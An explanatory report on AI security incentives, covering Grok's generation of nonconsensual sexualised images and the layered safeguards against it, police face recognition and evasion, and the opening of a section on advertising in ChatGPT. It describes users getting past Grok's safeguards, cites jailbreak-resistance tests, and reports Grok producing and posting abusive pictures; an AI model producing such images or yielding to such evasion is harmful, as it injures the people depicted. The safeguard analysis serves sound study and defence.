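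### What xAI did, and its own account

X's first public response was to warn users. In early January, its safety account posted that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Star Tribune's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* reports that journalists who asked about the pictures at first got only the reply "legacy media lies".

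On 8 or 9 January, depending on the report, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. The stated reason, according to DW, was to stop anonymous users from abusing them. Lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, Fortune).

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also blocked users from generating such pictures on X in places where they were illegal. These limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

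xAI blames the users. In November 2026 the company said that people had deliberately broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively" to get around its safeguards, and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes this statement. It adds that Grok is designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people, and that those who try to make them should face prosecution.

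Before 14 January, Grok's safeguards usually did little to stop a user who asked it to put a real woman in a bikini. Users still chose to make these requests, and some probably evaded safeguards. The company took two weeks from the start of the surge to announce a block. CCDH estimates that Grok posted about 270,000 sexualised pictures a day for much of that time.

### What each party gained

The user got a free picture and an audience for it, and X got traffic, which helps a social network sell advertising. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the pictures.

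Charging for the image tools considerably reduced the number of pictures, and a card payment makes a user easier to trace. But charging also earns the owner money, which few safeguards do. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which Lefkowitz argued that X had monetised the feature without dealing with the underlying risk.

Subscriptions from abusers were probably a small part of the gain. Fontana and colleagues collected their sample after the paywall and found 839 users behind the confirmed cases in it. If each paid about $8 a month, X would have lost less than $7,000 a month by banning them all. There were more abusers than the sample included, but xAI probably gained more from a general reputation for permissiveness, and the attention it brought, than from abusers' fees.

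The people depicted had no say. Many were X users, so X risked losing some of them, but leaving X wouldn't have stopped anyone from uploading their photos. In January, attorneys general from across the United States asked xAI to let every X user decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. That would help people who post their own pictures, but it would not have helped one teenager now suing in Tennessee, whose abuser used photos from a school yearbook and a homecoming event.

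### Did the business model cause the weak safeguards?

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Virginia's attorney general alleges that Musk and colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes the complaint, which also cites the marketing of a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. No court has ruled on these allegations.

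The desire to sell subscriptions and get people to use image tools doesn't seem enough to explain Grok's weak safeguards, because OpenAI and Google have the same motives and their safeguards seem to have been stronger. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that in June 2026 ChatGPT and Claude immediately blocked the kind of request that Grok still fulfilled. ChatGPT is the better comparison because its image tool competes directly with Grok's, while Anthropic sells Claude mainly for text and code and loses little by refusing pictures.

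Grok may have differed from its rivals only in degree. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) notes that eight US senators wrote to several AI companies besides X about such pictures on 13 January.

Nobody has measured how much more often Grok produced abusive pictures than ChatGPT or Gemini did. Grok's pictures appeared in public, where researchers could sample them by the thousand, while most ChatGPT and Gemini pictures stayed in private chats. A few refused test requests don't show how often a tool produces abusive pictures. The companies also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. xAI was trying to catch up with larger rivals, Musk had promoted Grok as rebellious, and its safety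 team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, contrasts that team with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The weak safeguards could have resulted from haste or conviction rather than a plan to profit from them.

Comparing xAI's policies across its own products and countries is more informative than comparing different companies, because the owner is the same. xAI restricted Grok on X, where the public could see the pictures, but left the Grok app and website more permissive. It blocked some pictures only in countries where they were illegal. Both choices suggest that xAI responded more to publicity and legal risk than to the harm, which doesn't depend on a country's law.

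Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on X that supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 study, Qiwei and colleagues reported sexual images posted without consent. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. Platforms have a strong reason to act on copyright reports because they can become liable under American law if they ignore them. In 2024 no comparable federal rule covered the nudity reports. The experiment concerned the removal of images rather than their creation, but it shows X using a capacity it already had when the law gave it a reason to.

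### Four layers, and what they cost

Safeguards aimed at the user can operate before, during or after image generation. A developer can start with the model itself, by leaving sexual images out of the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. This takes staff time and computing, and it can make the model worse at legitimate work. It is also imprecise for photo editing, because the same change of clothes may be harmless when a fashion designer requests it and abusive when a stranger does.

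The owner can also check each request before the model starts work. A list of forbidden words costs almost nothing to run, but Fontana and colleagues found that many abusive requests look innocent on their own. The harm often comes from the combination of the words, the person in the photo and the earlier conversation. Checking all three requires a second model that can understand images, which the owner must pay to run on every request.

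A check of the finished picture can catch problems that weren't apparent from the request. By then the owner has already paid to generate the picture, and the check adds a delay for everyone. It also has to determine whether the picture shows a real person, perhaps by comparing it with the photo the user supplied. The check is especially valuable on X because it can block a picture before Grok publishes it.

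Account limits and bans target users rather than individual images. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. Suspending every user after their first case would have prevented about 45% of the total, if X had noticed each case immediately and nobody had returned under another name. The owner loses customers and has to examine users' requests, which creates a privacy problem.

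The owner can also report users to the authorities. xAI sends tips about AI-made child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Reporting does little to deter offenders if the reports don't identify them. The center has said that over 90% of xAI's tips are unusable because they lack key information, according to Harrison Dupré.

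### Refusing honest users

Every check also stops some people who have done nothing wrong. A shop may want to change the colour of a swimsuit in its catalogue, or a woman may want to edit her own holiday photo. If the tool refuses, they have to argue with it, find another tool or give up.

To find abusive pictures, Fontana and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that can interpret text and images, on 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made a picture. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these as sexualised pictures that the user had explicitly requested. If X had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped those 1,526 pictures and wrongly refused another 1,117. That is only about 2.3% of legitimate requests, but it would have been 42% of all refusals, because abusive requests are much rarer than legitimate ones.

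Human review of flagged requests would reduce these errors, but it would be slow and expensive, and reviewers would have to look at disturbing material all day. Fontana and colleagues used a single reviewer for most of the work to limit this harm.

The refund rule can make a British bank stop too many payments, but the owner of an image tool has nearly the opposite incentives. Subscribers complain at once when the tool refuses a harmless request, while an abusive picture that the tool fails to block does the owner little harm unless the law or the press intervenes. Without that pressure, the owner may well block too few pictures.

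### How well the layers hold

Grok's new safeguards had a visible effect. The share of its pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to its first report. Much of this fall came before X's announcement on the 14th, so the paywall or unannounced changes may have caused part of it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in other revealing outfits.

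The abuse continued after all the measures that X announced in January. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and found that Grok had fulfilled an explicit request for a sexualised picture in 3.05% of the conversations where it made an image. The share was 2.94% when they excluded users who presented themselves as the subject. Such cases appeared throughout the five weeks. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and they included private individuals as well as celebrities and politicians.

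This 3% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, which included any picture of someone in swimwear. The true share may be somewhat higher than 3%, because the reviewer saw only conversations that the software had flagged. In a check of 100 unflagged conversations, the software appears to have missed one case. The same rate across all 47,000 unflagged conversations would add several hundred cases.

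Developers have built stronger protections against other dangers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic developed mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to evade the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing.

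Even strong layers of safeguards mostly just delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the effort required was rising. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Delay works better against a bored user on X than against a determined criminal, which made the task easier for Grok's owner. But the task was also harder in one respect, because many honest people ask to change the clothes in an image, while few ask for help with a pathogen.

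### Models that nobody can recall

Most of these layers depend on the owner running the model, so they don't restrict the user of an open-weight model. The developer can't see the requests or ban anyone, and releasing an improved version doesn't replace the copies people already have. Websites can remove the altered models they distribute, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times in total.

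The developer therefore has to act before release. Training a model to refuse gives limited protection, because users can partly undo it. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data gives longer-lasting protection, since a user then has to teach the model something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of a fairly small model. This did not reduce the model's general ability, and the model resisted a substantial amount of later training on such text. However, it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the request.

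Removing training data can drive users away. In November 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, after filtering adult images from its training data. The filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1 with a less strict filter.

In a recent attempt involving hacking, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced on 23 October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It failed twice as many of the test's tasks as before, but kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The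 model probably kept so much of this skill because hacking has a lot in common with ordinary programming, which Moonshot's customers want it to do well.

Moonshot gave up some ability that customers would have valued to protect strangers whose computers the model might otherwise help attack. This is some evidence against the view that owners protect only those who pay them, although Moonshot may also have wanted to avoid trouble with governments. Honest security testers lose the ability too. The developer of a hosted model can relax a filter for testers whose identity it has checked, but a gap in the training data affects everyone.

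### Regulators and lawsuits

Some governments acted within days. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI immediately lost users. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation into X that month, with a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's October warning to X was about illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

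The European Commission also opened a formal investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle reports that the investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December. X had published three annual risk reports, and none assessed Grok, so the owner's threat model left out its own product. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in the reports because it was either part of X's service or a closely related system.

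By June, Canada's privacy commissioner had preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in protection from the start, according to InternetUA. The commissioner had seen no evidence that the new limits worked. French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, Le Monde reported in March.

In the United States, people depicted in the images have begun to sue, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, and three teenagers in Tennessee. xAI's argument that users are to blame matters in these cases because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is disputed whether the law also protects a company whose own model made and posted the picture. xAI has also sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, Moon (2026)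 reported in July in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026, asking courts to ban the alleged practices, impose penalties and make the companies give up any illegal profits. The last remedy would address the incentive directly by removing the gain from weak safeguards, even where nobody can put a price on the harm. The states also allege that Grok can still make such pictures.

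SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. Even if the people in CCDH's three million pictures received all of it, they would get only about $177 per picture. But $530 million is far more than a larger safety team would cost, so the company may regret not spending more on safety.

Since May 2026 the US Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove sexual images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. This gives reports of such images some of the legal force that copyright reports already had, but victims still have to find the images first.

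### The European ban

The European Union has gone further by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate pictures of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, through three additions to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

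The ban covers apps whose only purpose is to undress people, and it also forbids companies to sell an AI system in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image editor such as Grok's could therefore break the law just by having weak safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities can take a product off the market, according to Euronews (2026).

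How far owners go to prevent abusive pictures will depend largely on what regulators consider reasonable. An owner that meets the standard avoids the fine even if some abusive pictures get through, so it has little reason to do more. Owners may stop at a list of forbidden words if regulators accept that, but they will have to pay for a check of the whole conversation and the finished picture if regulators expect one. The problem is harder for developers of open-weight models, because they can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

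Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. A new rule may also have little effect on users. Fontana and colleagues cite a study by Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) of three forums for making such pictures, where activity continued after the United States introduced a new law. But a regulator can more easily reach a company that sells subscriptions in Europe than anonymous forum members, because the company has an address and revenue.

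## Face recognition: people who want to evade a system they never chose

Better security for Grok's image editor would have protected the people in its pictures, but third parties scanned by a face recognition system may want it to fail. The user is a police officer or a shop's security guard trying to identify someone. The person being scanned usually did not ask for the search and may not notice it. The owner, such as a police force or a retailer, wants the system to work on everyone, including people who hide their faces, so it has a reason to secure the system against the people it scans.

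### From a picture to an alert

Face recognition software first finds a face in an image. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on many photographs to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The system compares the new template with those in a database, scores the similarity of each pair, and counts any score above a set threshold as a match.

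Police use face recognition in several ways. In live face recognition, a camera scans every passer-by and compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for (5 Essex Chambers, *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails*, 2026). In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with stored photographs. Officers can also photograph someone in the street to find out who they are.

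A false match occurs when the system mistakes one person for another, and a missed match when it fails to recognise someone in the database. As with a bank's fraud scores, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones, and innocent people bear much of the harm from false matches.

### A search in a large crowd

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institute, tested the face recognition system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At one setting, the system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 of everyone else. If 120,000 people walked past a camera and ten of them were on a watchlist of 10,000, a system with those rates would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 20 others. About 20 of its 29 alerts would be false, despite the low error rate for people not on the list.

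In general, if *C* people who are not on the list walk past, *f* is the chance of wrongly flagging each of them, *w* is the number of listed people in the crowd and *d* is the chance of recognising each one, the share of alerts that are false is

*f* × *C* / (*f* × *C* + *d* × *w*).

When *C* is thousands of times larger than *w*, even a tiny *f* can produce mostly false alerts.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each name on it is another person a passer-by might resemble. With a list of 1,000, the laboratory's false alert rate fell to about one in 60,000, which would mean two false alerts in this crowd. Even if only five of the ten people were still on the shorter list, the camera would detect four or five of them, and about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct.

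### Results from British streets

The Met now reports a much lower error rate than in this example. Its system wrongly flagged ten people among more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, or about one in 300,000. The Met probably achieves this partly with a stricter threshold, which also lets more wanted people pass. Nobody can count those people, because the police don't know who walked past unrecognised.

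The table compares the Met's year with three smaller operations. The Croydon figures come from SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the railway figures from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The daily news digest Crow's Nest, in *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), attributes the Norwich result to the Norwich Evening News.

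| Operation | Faces scanned or people passing | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met pilot in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | Not stated | 173 |
| London rail police trial, 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Norwich, November 2026 | Over 7,000 | 0 | 0 |

The railway trial cost £320,000. It produced one false alert, about as many as expected from the Met's error rate for a crowd of that size, so the software wasn't necessarily any worse than in Croydon. The crowd may have included few of the people the rail police were looking for.

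The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. It doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no facial recognition cameras, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall the cameras caused.

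A correct match also doesn't mean the police want to arrest the person. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were correctly on the list but had apparently done nothing that justified an arrest that day. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects in *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* that most people flagged in the Met's annual figures were not wanted for arrest. The false alert rate can't settle this objection, because it measures whether the software recognised the right person, not whether that person belonged on the list.

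### Errors that fall unevenly

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's reply that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept unless roughly half the people scanned were Black. If 40% were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. But the imbalance may come from the watchlist rather than the software. People tend to resemble others of the same ethnicity, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

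Larger official tests have found bias in some software. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms from many developers and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some ethnic groups than for others. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police paused live scanning after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

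The most serious documented errors have come from retrospective searches. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) links poor accuracy on darker skin to several wrongful arrests of Black men in the United States. Human checks can also fail. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

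Live scanning has a better record in Britain. The Met says no false alert led to an arrest in its reporting year. Of the ten people wrongly flagged, officers did not stop four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. South Wales Police told Computer Weekly that live scanning had never led to a wrongful arrest there and had produced no false alerts for several years.

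A false match can be frightening even without an arrest. The Met's system once mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and Thompson had to persuade the police that the match was wrong. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* recounts that officers stopped him in central London and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

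### When the attacker is the one at risk

Security researchers use the word "attacker" for someone who tries to make a machine-learning system fail. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney and colleagues argue that this word hides a political choice. Bruce Schneier, whose views on integrity appear in the first section, is a co-author. Their argument has four premises.

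1. People subject to a system often had no say in it and can't leave it. To opt out of Clearview AI, a company that collects faces from the internet, a person had to send it a picture of their government identity document.
2. Some attacks protect such people. A photographer can alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the protesters. Other attacks can show that a company trained its system on someone's photograph without permission, or that a lender's model takes race into account.
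3. The system can't distinguish motives. A masked protester and a masked bank robber look the same to it.
4. A defence that stops the robber therefore stops the protester too.

Making a system more robust can therefore strengthen its owner against the people it scans. A US military research programme aimed to make AI safe and impossible to deceive, and Albert and colleagues ask whom that AI would be safe from.

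They also describe an arms race in which protesters cover their faces and the state buys software that recognises partly covered faces. When the protesters find another disguise, the state eventually identifies them by how they walk. Each step is a reasonable response to an attack, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than when they started.

The second premise is weaker in practice, because disguises often fail. Smart notes that tools for evading face recognition typically lack strong guarantees. The owner can also keep a photograph and search it again later with better software, when the person in it can no longer change the disguise.

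In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few security researchers build tools for the people being scanned. They read 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that required each paper to include a statement on the work's wider effects. Of the 88 papers that included one, 62 treated robustness as good whatever the system was for. Thirty-eight described attackers as bad and defenders as good, eight rejected that view, and 42 took no clear position.

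The first finding is stronger than the second. Only 43% of the statements called attackers bad and defenders good, although these made up 83% of the statements that took a position. Most statements mainly repeated the paper's conclusions, so they may show what researchers write to satisfy a conference rule more than what they believe. Still, if few researchers ask who needs protection from a system, its owner will get better defences than the people it scans. Military funding from the US and other countries may contribute to this, since 32 of the 91 papers received it.

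### Gaming the system, and new rules against it

*The Incompatible Incentives of Private Sector AI* (Slee, 2019) explains why this conflict is likely wherever an algorithm sorts people. People who care about the result have a reason to change the data the algorithm receives. How far they go depends on how difficult or expensive the change is, how strongly it affects the result and how much the result matters to them. Covering one's face is easy, can defeat a match and may prevent an arrest.

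As people adapt, the algorithm becomes less accurate, because they no longer resemble the data it learned from. The owner then needs to govern how people behave by setting rules. Slee gives the example of a man in London who covered his face during a trial of live scanning. He objected when police questioned him, and they fined him £90. Someone who tries to avoid the system can therefore be flagged as suspicious for unusual behaviour and also punished for breaking a rule.

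Slee also expects these problems to stay hidden in early trials, when few people have a reason to adapt. This is a reason to be cautious about Croydon's 173 arrests. The Met planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's main shopping street, from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). Wanted people can learn where a permanent camera is and avoid the street, while the shoppers it scans every day have less reason to.

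### The case against evasion

Slee's reasoning also supports the police. People wanted for serious crimes have the most to lose from a match, so they have the strongest reason to use any tool that defeats the cameras. The Croydon arrests included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, and one registered sex offender later received a two-year prison sentence. Over a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests involved people linked to violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A system that anyone could defeat would have found fewer of these people, whose victims had no choice about being put in danger.

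Some people benefit when a camera recognises them. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that a police inspector in Bolton said the technology helped officers find missing people as well as wanted ones. A lost child or a confused elderly person has no reason to evade the search. The results in the table above do not include the number of missing people found, so it is hard to tell how large this benefit is.

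Accurate face recognition could also reduce wrongful stops, but only if it replaces some of the stops officers make based on a description or their own suspicion. Officers often stop the wrong person this way, and about 70% of stop and searches in England and Wales lead to no further action. Ten false alerts in a year is a small number by comparison, but the published results don't show whether the cameras replace any of these stops.

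Robustness can also help people who aren't trying to hide. Software that copes with hats, shadows and bad camera angles is less likely to mistake a passer-by for someone else. A defence that stops researchers from extracting private data from a model also stops criminals from extracting people's faces from it.

These arguments are convincing when police are looking for a short list of dangerous suspects in a country with independent courts. They are weak in the case Albert and colleagues had in mind, a government using face recognition to crush a peaceful protest. A developer can sell the same software for both purposes, and it will resist disguises equally well in both. The same police force can also change its watchlist overnight without replacing any cameras.

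### Immigration officers, protests and shops

British immigration officers have tested face recognition cameras in Manchester to find people wanted for immigration offences or facing deportation, according to a December 2026 LBC report cited in Crow's Nest's *UK Home Office deployed live facial…* (2026). The officers work for the Home Office, which is also drafting the new law on police use of face recognition.

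American immigration agents often scan one person at a time. During a campaign in Minnesota in 2026, they used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they met and search for their faces in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that using the app this way extends immigration enforcement into general surveillance of both immigrants and citizens. In June, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) described a plan to give the immigration agency's tool to thousands of police officers.

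Large databases make false matches much more likely. The London laboratory's result implies a chance of about one in 60 million that any two different faces will match. At that rate, a search of 60 million photographs would produce an average of one false match per person scanned. An agency can use a stricter threshold and show the agent only the closest match, but if the person isn't in the database, that match will be someone else.

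People who watch the authorities can also end up in government records. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) uses court records from Maine to show how data that immigration agents collect about someone can reach border officers who screen travellers. In India, the Supreme Court has asked for a response to a legal challenge against face recognition at protests, according to *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026). Albert and colleagues worried about people like these observers and protesters, who may have committed no crime and still have good reason not to want the state to identify them.

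Shops use face recognition to spot people they suspect of theft or violence. A shop gains from every theft it prevents but loses only one customer's spending if it wrongly turns someone away. Its own staff can decide who goes on the watchlist. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years because it had wrongly treated customers as shoplifters.

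A trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets had better safeguards. The country's privacy commissioner reported in 2025 that the system had produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The trial therefore depended heavily on staff checks, which screened out about 31% of alerts. The commissioner found that the trial complied with privacy law, and an evaluation estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%.

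### Masks and the law on live scanning

Some laws restrict face coverings rather than face recognition. Police in England and Wales can order people to remove face coverings in an area where a senior officer has authorised it. Nassau County, New York, banned most masks in public in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. Such laws existed before face recognition, but they now also help camera owners, much as Slee's argument predicts.

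American immigration agents often wear masks while they scan people's faces. The government says the masks protect agents from harassment, and protesters give a similar reason for covering their faces. Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to unmask and show their badges, because it was probably unconstitutional interference with the federal government.

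In Britain, Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's live scanning policy in the High Court, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to scan and whom to look for. The court rejected the challenge on 21 April in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). According to Local Government Lawyer, the court held that the policy respected the rights to private life, free expression and peaceful assembly.

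Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the legal challenge was narrow and left significant questions open. The court considered whether the Met's rules were clear and foreseeable enough. Police can still scan more people than the results justify under a policy that meets that test.

The Home Office announced in November that it would introduce a specific law anyway. The law would let police use live scanning only when they believed wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules, and shops would have a separate code. The announcement mainly concerns police forces, so it isn't clear how far the watchdog's powers would cover immigration officers.

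The European Union is stricter. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

### Limiting the owner

Smart argues that policy is often a better response to surveillance than evasion is, because a ban on a harmful use protects people who have no disguise. Several measures weaker than a ban can also limit what the owner does with the system without making it easier for a wanted criminal to fool.

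A narrow watchlist protects passers-by from false matches, as the crowd example shows, and limits who the police can look for. The rule has to restrict the list, because restricting the location may achieve little. A street as busy as Oxford Street probably has a wanted person on it most of the time, so the Home Office's proposed test could allow scanning there every day.

Deleting the templates of people who don't match prevents a camera from building a record of everyone's movements. The police lose little by doing this when they are looking only for people on a list, and the Met already does it. But passers-by can't check that the deletion happened, so an outside inspector needs to.

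Logs deter officers from searching for personal reasons. American police databases of car number plates show why logs are needed. In December 2026, Crow's Nest listed three officers who had used plate data to track a former partner, including a deputy in Illinois accused of searching for his ex's plate more than 400 times. A log can prove such misuse, but someone has to check it regularly to catch the misuse early.

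To get a warrant, an officer must justify a search to a judge beforehand. Montana has generally required one for police face recognition searches since 2023. Warrants work well when police have a picture of one suspect. They suit live scanning less well, since a judge can't consider every passer-by but can approve the place, time and watchlist.

Developers could also turn away clients with poor human rights records and refuse to help them defeat protesters' disguises, as Albert and colleagues want. Several large companies did stop selling face recognition to American police in June 2020, after pressure from researchers, protesters and their own staff. But Albert and colleagues admit that voluntary promises have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware, and a police force can buy from another company.

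Outside testing can reveal errors that the owner has little reason to look for. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that Britain's data regulator has audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The Home Office has also had a new algorithm for retrospective searches independently tested and says it is free of bias. Forces can start using it in 2027.

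The algorithm British police are due to replace shows why test results need legal force. After a test found that it produced many more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, police chiefs raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month, The Guardian reported in December 2025.

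## Advertising in ChatGPT: accurate answers and paid placement

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, written two years before Google began selling ads, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and away from the needs of people searching. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that an engine selling ads to phone companies could justify that result to those companies. They worried especially about small biases, such as a slight boost for friendly companies, because these would be very hard to detect and could still affect the market.

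ChatGPT's owner, OpenAI, now has the same conflict of interest. Its users want accurate answers, and its advertisers want to influence what those users buy. Unlike people scanned by a police camera, who may hope the system fails, ChatGPT's users chose it and want it to work. They need protection from an owner that could earn more by favouring advertisers.

### From a test to $3 billion a year

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026) reports that Google had insisted two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads are for logged-in adults who use the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI does not show ads to people on more expensive plans, or to anyone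 who says they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. Free users can also opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day.

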